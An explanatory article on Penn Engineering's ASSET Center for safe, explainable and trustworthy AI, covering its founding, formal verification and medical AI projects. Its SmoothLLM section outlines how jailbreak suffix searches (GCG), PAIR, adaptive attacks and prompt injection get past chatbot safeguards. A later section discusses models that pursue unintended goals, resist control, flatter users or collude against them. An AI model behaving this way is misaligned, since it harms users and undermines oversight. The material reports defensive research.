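# The ASSET Center at Penn Engineering: its founding, mission and development since 2022

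## How the center was founded and why its director matters

The ASSET Center is an artificial intelligence research center at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia, within the School of Engineering and Applied Science, known as Penn Engineering. Its name stands for "AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness". Its members look for ways to make AI systems safe, explain the systems' decisions, and give people good grounds for relying on them. Penn announced the center in April 2022 with the computer scientist Rajeev Alur as director, and he has run it ever since.

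Alur became known for work in a field where researchers prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Such proofs are usually hard to produce for systems that learn from data. The center still promises tools that let designers guarantee how AI systems behave, so it helps to know what a guarantee meant in Alur's earlier work. Almost everything on record about the founding comes from Penn.

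### What Penn had already decided

ASSET began as part of a much larger spending plan. According to the Penn Office of the President, Amy Gutmann, then the university's president, launched a five-year, $750 million investment in science, engineering and medicine on November 16, 2021. Much of the money was for purposes unrelated to AI. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn to invest $750 million in science, engineering, medicine, including DRL renovations* (2021) lists purposes ranging from vaccine development and gene therapy to repairs on a 1954 laboratory building with broken heating and burst pipes.

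The plan included IDEAS (Innovation in Data Engineering and Science), a data science initiative led by Penn Engineering. IDEAS was to commit $60 million to faculty hiring and research, according to Penn Engineering's *Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS)*. Penn Engineering's *Investing in Penn's Data Science Ecosystem* (December 2021) lists three areas in which the school wanted new professors: AI for scientific discovery, trustworthy AI for autonomous systems, and the connections between AI and the human brain. Trustworthy AI was therefore in the hiring plan four months before Penn announced a center for it.

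That plan used "trustworthy" in a fairly narrow sense, for algorithms that work reliably in situations their training did not cover. Penn researchers were already working on this problem at the PRECISE Center for embedded computing, at the GRASP robotics laboratory, and in projects on AI-based aircraft control funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency.

Plans for the building that ASSET would later move into predate the center. In November 2019, the Penn alumnus Harlan Stone gave $25 million toward a data science building at 34th and Chestnut Streets, according to PhillyVoice's *Penn announces $25 million gift to construct Data Science Building* (2019). Penn broke ground on October 1, 2021, about six weeks before Gutmann launched the $750 million plan, and named the building Amy Gutmann Hall. The school expected to finish it in 2024.

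### The announcement of April 2022

Evan Lerner posted news of the center on Penn Engineering's blog on April 14, 2022, and Penn Engineering's news archive gives the same date. The ASSET Center now uses the text as its *About ASSET* page.

Penn presented the center as a way to get its existing groups in machine learning, programming languages, natural language processing (software that handles human language), robotics and human-computer interaction to work together. These groups do not normally share methods. A programming-languages researcher may spend a year proving something about code, while a human-computer interaction researcher watches people use a device and asks what they thought it was doing. Penn argued that building trust in AI requires several branches of computer science and the involvement of the people expected to trust it.

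To bring this about, the school said it would hire faculty in the area, hold workshops across disciplines, and give seed funding to projects that came out of them. Medicine was to be the first field. Penn did not specify a budget, the number of posts or the size of the grants in the announcement. The university's technology transfer office was also helping Alur work out a partnership model for companies, according to the Penn Center for Innovation's *New ASSET Center*.

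Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn Engineering, justified the center by arguing that AI will reach its potential only if its users can trust it, and that Penn Engineering was unusually well placed to lead because of its partnerships with clinicians, health care experts and social scientists. The second claim had at least some basis, since the collaboration with medical researchers began before the center did. Alur and colleagues from the engineering and medical schools ran three workshops on trustworthy AI for medicine that same April, after a first one in December 2021, according to Penn DBEI's *SEAS/PSOM Workshop Series on Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2022).

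Penn made the center public on April 14 but has since used a later starting date. Pappas (2023), in *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*, wrote that the center "was born" in the summer of 2022. Pappas did not tie that date to a particular event, such as an opening, a first grant or a first hire. Penn may have announced the center in spring before it started work in summer, but Penn has not said so.

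The center's name has also changed slightly. Pappas still used the launch version, "Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness", in November 2023. By October 2024 it had become "Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy", the form used in Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024) and on the center's home page. The initials are the same, and nothing suggests that the aims changed.

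### Why Alur?

In both of its notices about the new center, Penn named Alur as inaugural director and gave his professorship, but it did not explain why it chose him. His earlier research closely fits the center's stated aim, though this does not establish that Penn chose him for that reason.

The research belongs to formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The usual alternative, testing, shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tried. With formal methods, a researcher describes both the program and the requirement mathematically, then tries to prove that the program meets the requirement on every possible input. In the ASSET Center's *Rajeev Alur Receives the 2024 Donald E. Knuth Prize*, Alur describes the goal of this work as making systems "more safe and trustworthy". Both "safe" and "trustworthy" appear in the center's name,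 which may reflect the influence of the research. But Alur had been director for two years when he said this, so the center may equally have influenced how he describes the research.

Alur won the Knuth Prize, an award for outstanding contributions to the foundations of computer science, two years after his 2022 appointment, but for work that began long before it. SIGACT's citation, *2024 Knuth Prize*, covers three decades of work, starting with timed automata, a model of systems that must act on time. Alur and David Dill, who invented the model together, had already won awards for it in 2008 and 2016.

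The citation also covers program synthesis, in which a person states what a program should do and software searches for a program that does it. Alur led a project on this, ExCAPE (Expeditions in Computer Augmented Program Engineering), with $10 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and a team from Penn and eight other institutions. Alur told Penn Today (2012) that coding had hardly changed in 20 or 30 years and was still slow, expensive and prone to error.

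In 2013 Alur and colleagues introduced a version called syntax-guided synthesis. The user supplies a logical specification, which defines exactly what counts as correct, and a grammar, which limits the programs the software may try. Suppose the user wants the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The grammar allows variables, comparisons and "if" statements. The software can then find "if x ≥ y then x, else y" and prove that it is correct for all numbers.

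### A proof about every run

Timed automata are the clearest example of a guarantee in this tradition. An ordinary finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. It captures the order of events but not how long they take. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) argued that this is inadequate for the control systems of "airplanes and toasters", where a correct action at the wrong moment is a failure.

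They addressed this by adding clocks. The core of a timed automaton consists of a set of events, a set of states, one or more start states, a set of clocks, and a set of transitions. Each transition has a starting state, a destination, and an event that triggers it. It may also reset some clocks to zero, and it may have a condition that the clocks must satisfy before it can occur, such as x < 2 for a clock x. All clocks advance at the same rate.

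Take a device that must respond less than two seconds after an alarm. Say it works in two steps, first confirming that the alarm is real and then responding. It needs one clock, x, and three transitions:

- From *idle* to *checking*, on "alarm". Reset x to 0.
- From *checking* to *acting*, on "confirm", only if x < 1. Reset x to 0.
- From *acting* to *idle*, on "respond", only if x < 1.

The requirement is a second, smaller automaton with its own clock, y. The alarm resets y, and a response is acceptable only while y < 2. Alur and Dill's first example is almost the same two-second automaton.

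A run is one possible history of the device, with the state and the clock readings at each event. In one run, the alarm sounds at 10.0 seconds, and the device confirms it at 10.7 and responds at 11.5. At that moment y reads 1.5, which is acceptable, but other runs could turn out differently. Testing can't cover them all, because the device can confirm at any instant within its allowed second, which makes the number of possible runs infinite.

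A proof covers every run. Let d be the time from alarm to confirmation and e the time from confirmation to response. The conditions on x imply that d < 1 and e < 1. At the response, y equals d + e, so y < 2.

That argument takes two lines by hand, but a real system may have dozens of clocks. Alur and Dill contributed an algorithm that does the work automatically. It uses the fact that most differences between clock readings do not matter. The requirement compares y only with 2, so a reading of 1.3 is equivalent to a reading of 1.4. Six cases cover every possible reading of y: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, the algorithm also tracks the order of their fractional parts, which determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. This reduces the infinite set of situations to a finite graph that a computer can search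 completely.

For the alarm device, the search finds no path to a response with y at 2 or more. If the designer relaxes the last condition from x < 1 to x < 2, the search finds a failure in which the alarm comes at 10.0, the confirmation at 10.9 and the response at 12.3, which is 2.3 seconds after the alarm. The designer gets this sequence of events to study along with the verdict.

Alur and Dill work through a similar but larger example, a gate at a railroad crossing. The train sends a signal at least two minutes before it enters the crossing. The controller takes a minute to react, and the gate closes within another minute. The designer wants to know that the gate is always down when a train is in the crossing and never stays down for more than ten minutes at a time.

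The guarantee has limits even here. It covers only the model, so if a worn part takes three seconds to do a one-second job, the proof no longer applies to the device. Alur and Dill also consider only endless sequences of events, so a device that freezes after the alarm has no run in the model, and the proof does not rule out that failure. Checking also becomes harder for larger systems, because the graph grows exponentially with the number of components. And if the requirement's automaton may choose freely between several moves on the same event, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system meets the requirement.

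### Why the proof does not carry over to a neural network

Now suppose a neural network that reads a car's camera has to raise the alarm when a pedestrian is in the road. A timed automaton can still handle the requirement that the car brake within two seconds of the network's report. The difficulty is the other requirement, that the network report a pedestrian whenever there is one.

Part of the difficulty is that the network's behavior comes from data. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the outputs matched the examples, so the network has no rules written by an engineer that someone could read, as the alarm device does with its three transitions. Penn made the same point at the launch when it called the internal logic of such systems opaque.

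The network is still an exact mathematical function, so a proof about it is possible in principle. In one common design, each unit is either on or off for a given image, and for any fixed on-off pattern the network reduces to a simple linear formula. A computer could go through the patterns one by one, much as Alur and Dill's algorithm goes through its cases. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and networks that process camera images have far more units. Methods that skip most of the patterns do work on small networks.

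The deeper problem is the missing specification, which faster computers do not solve. A requirement such as "respond within two seconds" is easy to write down, but no one has a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. It would have to include a man half hidden behind a van and exclude a woman on a billboard. Engineers train networks on labeled examples because they lack such a formula; if they had one, they could program it directly. Without it, they have no precise statement of correct pedestrian detection to prove.

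Researchers can prove a narrower property that can be stated exactly. For example, they might show that no small change in the brightness of one photograph's pixels will alter the network's answer. This guarantee covers infinitely many images. But if the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it will also miss her in the slightly altered versions.

In 2023 Alur listed formal methods alongside machine learning, statistics and natural language processing as the expertise the center would need, and he has not suggested that formal methods alone can close this gap. By his account, the problem was still open three years after the launch. Alur (2025) and four co-authors wrote that the inner workings of complex AI models are not transparent to users and that the models' predictions come with no safety guarantees.

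## What the center means by safe, explainable and trustworthy

Under the ASSET Center's stated mission, designers should be able to guarantee that an AI system does what they designed it to do, and users should be able to trust it to do what they expect.

A system can do what its designers intended and still not deserve its users' trust. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks an AI model for treatment advice. The doctor wants the best treatment for her patient, and the model also prefers good treatments, but it favors drugs from the company that sponsors it. If the company wanted that preference, the model is working as its designers intended, and proof of this would not reassure the doctor.

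Users can misunderstand what a system is designed to do even when nobody means to mislead them. Engineers may design a driver-assistance system for highways and show that it is safe there, while the owner assumes that it also works in town. A guarantee about the design protects users only if they know what conditions the system was designed for.

### Safety

In its launch announcement, the ASSET Center defined a safe system as one that makes correct decisions, such as stopping a self-driving car at a red light. The definition also requires the system to respond sensibly when it lacks information, detect its own mistakes and handle ambiguous or unexpected situations.

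This leaves out people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Alur and four co-authors included them three years later in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a one-day meeting the center hosted. The report groups definitions of safety by whether they concern the state of the system (a car never exceeds the speed limit), its resistance to attackers, or the people who deal with it. Participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

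SmoothLLM, which Penn researchers published in 2023, is a defense against attackers who "jailbreak" chatbots. AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker uses a computer to search for a string of odd-looking characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. One such attack, GCG, uses about 256,000 queries to find a string.

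Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile. With some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of the characters made the attack fail more than 99% of the time. Their defense exploits this in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the user's prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Classify each answer as harmful or harmless, and take a majority vote.
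4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

A few typos usually disable the attacker's string but leave an ordinary question understandable. Voting across the altered copies then makes the result more reliable, provided each copy is likely enough to defeat the attack on its own. With ten copies, the defense needs at least five harmless answers, since a tie counts as harmless. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, the vote succeeds 99.4% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the vote succeeds about 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using one copy.

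In Penn's public account, Pappas said the algorithm cut the success rate of certain jailbreaks of ChatGPT from 80% to less than 1%. The figures in the paper vary by model. The GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available language models, and SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that works through the prompt's meaning, which survives typos.

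But it needs several queries for each prompt, and the typos make the model a little less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. In one setting, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a standard question-answering test, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues also proved a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack, which is about as close as chatbot research comes to the guarantee in the mission statement. The proof assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters in its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on small versions of the same two models and concluded that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as they changed more characters, but did not drop to zero. In one case, their fitted curve was still at nearly 10% after ten changes.

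They offer a weaker guarantee, under which an attack has a small probability of surviving the changes. That probability must be estimated from known attacks, and a new kind of attack may be more likely to survive.

Attackers can also study a defense and design attacks to get around it. Robey and colleagues tried this against SmoothLLM and found their adapted attack no stronger than the ordinary one. But *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes later experiments in which adaptive attackers got past most of the published defenses they faced. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. SmoothLLM was not among the defenses in that second comparison, but it still seems wise to read "less than 1%" as a result about particular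 attacks known at the time.

### Explainability

In its launch text, Penn promised techniques to reveal the hidden reasoning of systems that learn from data, so that programmers could understand how the input causally affects the decision. This causal standard is demanding. A chatbot will readily give a fluent explanation of its answer, but that explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

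One approach, which Penn researchers have worked on, is to build the explanation into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores the input on a short list of concepts that people understand. A simple formula then computes the decision using only those scores.

Imagine a car that decides whether to brake using three concepts, each with a score from 0 to 1. The formula is:

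braking score = 2 × (red light) + 3 × (pedestrian in the road) + 1 × (brake lights ahead)

The car brakes if the braking score is at least 1. For one camera image, the network gives 0.9 for the red light, 0.1 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for brake lights. The braking score is 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.3, so the car brakes, and the red light accounts for most of the score. An engineer can check this by setting the red-light value to 0, which lowers the braking score to 0.5, so the car drives on.

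This explanation is faithful for the second stage, meaning that it describes what the model actually does there. But the first stage is still an ordinary neural network, and "red light" is only the name its designers gave to one of its outputs. If other cars were stopped at the intersection in nearly all the training images with a red light, the network may have learned to detect stopped cars instead. It would then output "red light", and the car would brake, because of the stopped cars. The explanation would seem correct until the car reached a red light at an empty intersection.

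Participants in the 2025 workshop thought a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. On that view, an unfaithful explanation is also a safety problem, because it hides the wrong reason from the people who could fix it. Engineers can look for such errors by testing the concept scores on images that separate the two possibilities, such as red lights without traffic, but only if they have already thought of the possible error.

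The list of concepts is another weak point. If nobody included "flooded road", the car cannot brake for one, even when the camera shows it clearly. Designers can add more concepts, but a list of several thousand is a poor explanation.

### Trustworthiness

At the launch, Alur described trustworthiness as depending on the person relying on the system. A patient with a device that decides on its own when to deliver medication may care mostly about safety, while a clinician who receives a diagnosis from an AI system may care more about having the reasons explained. An opaque device with an excellent record might therefore deserve the patient's trust but not the clinician's, because the clinician would have no way to tell when to overrule it.

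Both would want to know how often the system is wrong. Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the center, told Pappas in 2023 about a component that would give chatbot users the probability that an answer is right and, if several answers were plausible, list them all. Conformal prediction is a general method for producing such lists with a guarantee.

Say a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses, and wants lists that contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For calibration, it takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose data weren't used to train the model. For each patient it computes an error score, here 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A score near 0 means the model gave the true diagnosis a high probability.

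The hospital sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as its threshold. Suppose it is 0.80. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis with an error score of at most 0.80, which means a model probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.30 and bronchitis 0.15, the list is pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 0.93, the list is pneumonia alone. The clinician can read a longer list as a sign that the prediction is less certain.

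The guarantee depends on how the new patient's true error score, which the hospital doesn't know yet, would rank when added to the other 99. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the rest, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90 in 100 chance of ranking 90 or lower, which puts it at or below the threshold. Tied scores can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce long and unhelpful lists.

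The assumption that the new case is "the same sort of case" is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an epidemic can break this assumption. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* raises this concern about statistical guarantees in general, since they rest on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

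Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the rest. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the hospital has met its target, but a patient in the smaller group faces a 30% chance that the list omits the true diagnosis. The hospital could calibrate separately for each group if it knows which groups matter and has enough cases from each. The overall average may be the wrong number for Alur's patient, who asks whether the system deserves *this* person's trust.

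### The argument for having a center

Penn's case for the center in the launch announcement comes down to three premises:

1. People will use AI for high-stakes decisions only if they trust it.
2. They will trust it only if its designers can guarantee its behavior and explain its decisions.
3. Guarantees and explanations require several branches of computer science and the help of the people whose trust is at stake.

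Penn held that before people regularly ride in autonomous cars or receive diagnoses from medical chatbots, they would need to trust these systems as much as they trust human drivers or doctors. In 2025, Alur and his co-authors also called lack of trust a daunting obstacle to using AI in clinics and autonomous robots. They argued for publicly funded safety research at universities, since companies find it hard to profit from safety and so give it less priority.

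The first two premises have not held up well as predictions. ChatGPT came out seven months after Penn announced the center and, according to Pappas, had 100 million users within two months. Those users had no guarantee that its answers were right and could not see how it reached them. Alur admitted in 2023 that the center had not expected the boom.

Penn was talking about cars and diagnoses, where the stakes are arguably higher than in most questions to a chatbot. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although nobody has proved that their cameras recognize every pedestrian. The riders presumably rely on the cars' record, or on the fact that other people ride in them.

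Explanations also do not reliably lead people to trust AI when they should. Experiments have given mixed results, and in some, people who saw an explanation became more willing to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easy to check, as a worked solution does, than when they only make it sound reasonable.

The center has a good reply to both objections, which is that it aims for *deserved* trust. A hundred million users are evidence that people rely on a system, but little evidence that they should. If explanations make people accept bad advice, that is a reason to study them more carefully. Alur's own definition supports this reading, because it concerns what would make a system trustworthy for a given person.

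The reply changes the argument, however. Penn presented trust as the key to realizing the potential of AI, which suggests that success means wider use. Research on deserved trust may find that people should use a system less, or not at all for some purposes. The second premise, in its new form, also needs more defense. Doctors deserve trust because of their training and record, without a proof about their brains, so the and argument must explain why an AI system would need one.

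The best reason to seek proof is probably scale. According to the 2025 report, one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that make the same unsafe choice. A good record is also weak evidence of safety in rare situations that have not come up yet, which a proof about every case would cover.

### Systems with goals their makers did not intend

Read literally, the mission covers one of the central worries about advanced AI, that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist their attempts to control it. Such a system would not be doing what it was designed to do. Most of the center's methods, though, address other problems. SmoothLLM protects a model that normally refuses harmful requests against outsiders who try to make it comply. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a system that behaved well in testing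 but differently in use would violate that assumption.

The 2025 workshop report comes closer in discussing AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. It calls for agents that are reliable, predictable and in line with ethical standards, and proposes formal verification to check that their behavior follows specifications set in advance. Its detailed discussion of agents is mostly about attackers, who might plant instructions in what an agent reads or corrupt its training data. The report asks whether it is even "conceivably feasible" to guarantee that an agent's actions are safe.

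Collina and colleagues address unintended goals more directly in a paper they revised in February 2026. Four of the five authors are at Penn, and Pappas mentions one of them, Surbhi Goel, in his account of the center's research. The researchers mostly attribute the conflict with users to the companies, but they note that the models themselves could have the wrong goals because their makers tried and failed to align them. They then ask whether a user could still do well by choosing among several flawed models.

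In the doctor's case, for example, suppose two drug companies each have their own model. Company A's model values a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if A makes the drug and minus 0.2 if B does. Company B's model has the opposite bias. The average of the two valuations is exactly the benefit to the patient, although neither model has that as its goal.

Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted average of the models' goals comes close to the user's own, competition among the models can serve the user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned model would. In one version, the user evaluates all the models and picks the one that serves her best, so a model that is too skewed toward its own goal loses her to a rival. The result holds at equilibrium, where no designer can gain by changing its model alone.

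They tested the assumption about averages by rewording one prompt to produce 100 slightly different AI personas, which judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the personas' judgments matched those from the original prompt substantially better than any single persona's did.

Random variations like these tend to cancel out, but a flaw that all the models share does not. If every model learned from its training to flatter the user, for example, the average would flatter the user too, and competition might even reward it. The theorems also leave the final action to a human who consults the models, such as a doctor asking for advice. They don't cover an agent that acts on its own, or several models that cooperate against the person using them, which are the cases that most worry people who fear a loss of control.

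## The first field of application: medicine

The ASSET Center started with medicine, although it could have started with robots or self-driving cars because Penn already had laboratories for robotics and embedded computing. Alur gave his fullest explanation of this choice two years later. Pappas (2024), in *Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants*, quotes him as saying that machine learning researchers know too little about clinical work and so can produce tools that doctors have no use for. Medical researchers know which problems matter, but they run into difficulties with explanation and trust when they apply AI to them.

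This is a good argument for collaboration, but it would apply equally to law or aviation. Medicine also suited Penn in particular because its engineering and medical schools are close to each other and strong in research, as the ASSET Center (2022) pointed out in its first call for research proposals.

### Workshops and seed grants

After the first workshop in December 2021, Alur and Konrad Kording organized three more in April 2022 with three colleagues from the medical school. According to Penn DBEI, one of the April workshops was about whether trustworthy AI for patients is a "pipe-dream", another was about whether clinicians will ever trust AI recommendations, and the last was about biased AI that perpetuates health disparities. This can happen when a system learns mostly from one group of patients and serves the others worse.

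Within months, the center and the Penn Institute for Biomedical Informatics (IBI), part of the medical school, offered seed grants to teams from across the university. Penn DBEI's *SEAS/PSOM Call for Proposals for Seed Funding in Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2022) dates the call to July 2022, with applications due that September. The winners' announcement is undated, but it must have come before January 31, 2024, the deadline for the second round, because the ASSET Center linked to the list of winners in its second call.

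A committee from both schools chose seven of 18 applications based on their clinical relevance, AI foundations and potential for impact, according to the ASSET Center. The grants were worth $100,000 a year. Each team paired medical researchers with colleagues from engineering or the Wharton School, Penn's business school. Their subjects included breast cancer risk, brain tumors, high blood pressure in pregnancy, and breathing support for preterm infants. One team wanted to predict psychiatric crises from smartphone data with calibrated probabilities, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk would have a crisis.

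Penn announced six more projects on June 6, 2024. One team planned to predict which laboratory tests a primary care patient needs and to tell the doctor how uncertain each recommendation is. Another planned to use a phone's face scanner to measure the bulging eyes of patients with Graves' disease.

### Glaucoma

The first-round project on glaucoma has a detailed published result. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can cause permanent vision loss. Almost half of the people with the most common form don't know they have it, because it causes no symptoms at first. It is more common and more severe in people of African ancestry, but few of them appear in the photographs used to train AI systems to detect it.

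The ophthalmologist Joan O'Brien and the computer scientist Osbert Bastani led a project to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. A primary care office could take the photographs and refer patients with suspicious results to a specialist. *Development of deep learning model to screen for primary open-angle glaucoma* (2026) describes a system that Li, Salowe and colleagues built from 64,129 photographs of 2,464 people who identified as being of African ancestry, 1,782 of whom had glaucoma.

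Clinics take several photographs at each visit because patients blink, so many of the pictures are poor. The system deals with a visit in three steps:

1. A neural network picks the six most informative photographs. It learned to do this from the choices of human graders.
2. A second network estimates the probability of glaucoma from each of the six.
3. The system averages the six estimates and reports glaucoma if the average is above 0.5.

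The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen case of glaucoma above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1. Judging every photograph separately gave 0.82. Keeping only the six best raised this to 0.90, about the same as with photographs the graders had picked, and averaging raised it to 0.925.

Bastani had told Pappas in 2023 that the work should help show where AI tools generalize from one group to another and where they do not. The evidence on this is less clear. A network trained on Penn's photographs reached 0.920 on patients in China, but it assessed single photographs, so this did not test the full three-step system. A network trained on the much smaller Chinese dataset reached only 0.611 on Penn's patients.

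To find out whether size explained the difference, Li and colleagues cut Penn's dataset down to the size of the Chinese one. A network trained on the smaller set scored 0.579 on the Chinese patients, and they concluded that size is critical. But it scored only 0.604 on Penn's own patients, so it had hardly learned to detect glaucoma in either group. The comparison shows that this number of Penn's photographs is too few to train a network, but not how much ancestry matters once a network has enough.

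Age may also have helped the system. The people with glaucoma were about 69 years old on average, compared with about 63 for the others, and Li and colleagues mention that AI can estimate age from images of the optic nerve. They plan to study how demographic differences affect the results.

They also acknowledge that the system does not fully meet a 1995 standard for glaucoma screening, which requires a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 95%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Even a test exactly at those thresholds would produce many false alarms. If a clinic screened 2,100 people, 100 of whom had glaucoma, the test would catch 85 of them and also flag 100 healthy people. This may be acceptable for a first check before a specialist's examination, which is the use Li and colleagues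 intend.

All the photographs came from one model of camera and from patients at eye clinics, so the team plans a new study with a camera that does not require eye drops to widen the pupil. Li and colleagues also concede that the performance of such AI models "cannot be guaranteed", which is the problem the center exists to solve. They credit a Penn grant for "Collaborative Research in Trustworthy AI for Medicine". They do not mention ASSET, but the grant's name and the team match the seed program.

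### Chest X-rays

A system that reads X-rays can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. If most of the pneumonia images in its training data came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, any small difference between the two scanners will predict the diagnosis. The system then fails when a third hospital uses it. Mark Yatskar, a computer scientist, and James Gee, a radiology professor, won a second-round seed grant to work on this problem.

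They had already published a method with colleagues in May 2024, shortly before Penn announced the grant. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a gift from ASSET but does not mention the seed program, so the paper is better read as groundwork for the project than as its result.

Their system, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck model, which bases its predictions only on its scores for concepts that people can understand. A language model, GPT-4, generates these concepts by turning passages from medical articles about a disease into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?" Each new question prompts another search of the articles, until there are 150 questions. A second language model then reads the written reports for 377,110 chest X-rays and records the answers they imply. The researchers use these labels to train a simple classifier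 for each question.

The last stage is a weighted sum of the 150 answers. A language model specifies in advance whether each answer should count for the diagnosis (+1) or against it (−1), and training penalizes weights that don't match. For a weight *w* and a specified sign *p*, the penalty is proportional to |tanh(*w*) − *p*|, where tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. If lung collapse should count for the diagnosis, this difference is 0.24 for a weight of 1 and 1.76 for a weight of −1. A weight can still end up with the opposite sign if the evidence in the data is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

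Yang and colleagues tested this with deliberately misleading data. In one dataset, all the training images with the disease came from patients of one sex, and all the images without it came from patients of the other. They then reversed the pattern in the test images. They did the same with age, race, the patient's position and the source of the image. The table gives the average accuracy on X-rays, with a standard fine-tuned neural network for comparison.

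| Test | Standard network | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading pattern still holds | 96.7% | 89.7% |
| Misleading pattern reversed | 17.0% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary datasets, no added pattern | 70.2% | 73.1% |

When the misleading pattern was the source of the image, the standard network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, because it had learned where the images came from and almost nothing about disease. KnoBo fell from 91.6% to 52.3%, which is far better but still about chance, since each test had two equally common answers. With age as the pattern, it scored 38.8%, below chance. KnoBo clearly still used the shortcuts, although the test is harsher than most hospitals would be and KnoBo lost no accuracy on ordinary X-rays.

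The concepts also have weaker medical backing than Penn's phrase "physician knowledge" suggests. Two medical students rated a sample of 30 X-ray concepts drawn from the PubMed database, the system's main source. The concepts scored 3.70 out of 4 for relevance, but only 2.77 for whether someone could check them in the image.

### Cancer prognosis and surgery

Two other projects depend more directly on whether doctors act on the results. In the first round, the computer scientist Mayur Naik and the physician Ravi Parikh proposed to predict which cancer patients are likely to die within 180 days. An accurate prediction could prompt a doctor to discuss palliative care while there is still time for it to help.

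They planned to use a neurosymbolic method, which would combine neural networks with explicit rules. The model would imitate a clinician who checks one item in a patient's health record, decides what to check next, and continues until reaching a conclusion. In principle, a doctor could then follow the steps and see where the model went wrong. The center's announcement describes this as a plan and gives no accuracy figures. In October 2025, Penn DBEI (2025) reported that Naik, Parikh and Qi Long, a biostatistician at the medical school, had won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health for Med-Scallop, a neurosymbolic software tool for health records.

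In the second round, the computer scientist Eric Wong and the surgeon Daniel Hashimoto proposed an AI assistant for operations such as gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon can accidentally injure the bile duct. AI systems can already predict which areas are safe, but according to Penn, expert surgeons ignore these predictions because the systems don't explain them. The new assistant would explain why an area is safe or unsafe in terms that match surgical knowledge, and surgeons could verify the explanation. Penn's announcement includes no test results.

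### The symposia and the ARPA-H award

On October 6, 2023, more than 100 people attended the center's first symposium, on trustworthy AI for health care. Pappas described it as the first of many that would explore other industries as well. The next symposium on record, which the center and IBI scheduled for April 25, 2025, in Amy Gutmann Hall, was also about health care. The ASSET Center's *Penn ASSET/IBI Symposium on Trustworthy AI for Health Care* listed a keynote by Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and talks on Penn's collaborative projects.

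By then Alur had won a much larger sum for medical AI. *AI Meets Medicine* (Scheffler, 2024) announced a four-year, $7 million award from ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. HigherGov's copy of the federal record, *D24AC00253*, lists the exact amount as $6,850,181 and the project dates as August 30, 2024 to August 29, 2028.

The center's members won this money and the Med-Scallop grant from the federal government, not from the center. The seed program may still have helped. Naik, Parikh and Wong are all on the ARPA-H team, and Alur cited the seed grants and the symposium as examples of how collaboration advances the field. According to the ASSET Center, Long, another leader of the project, credited funding from IBI and Penn's Abramson Cancer Center.

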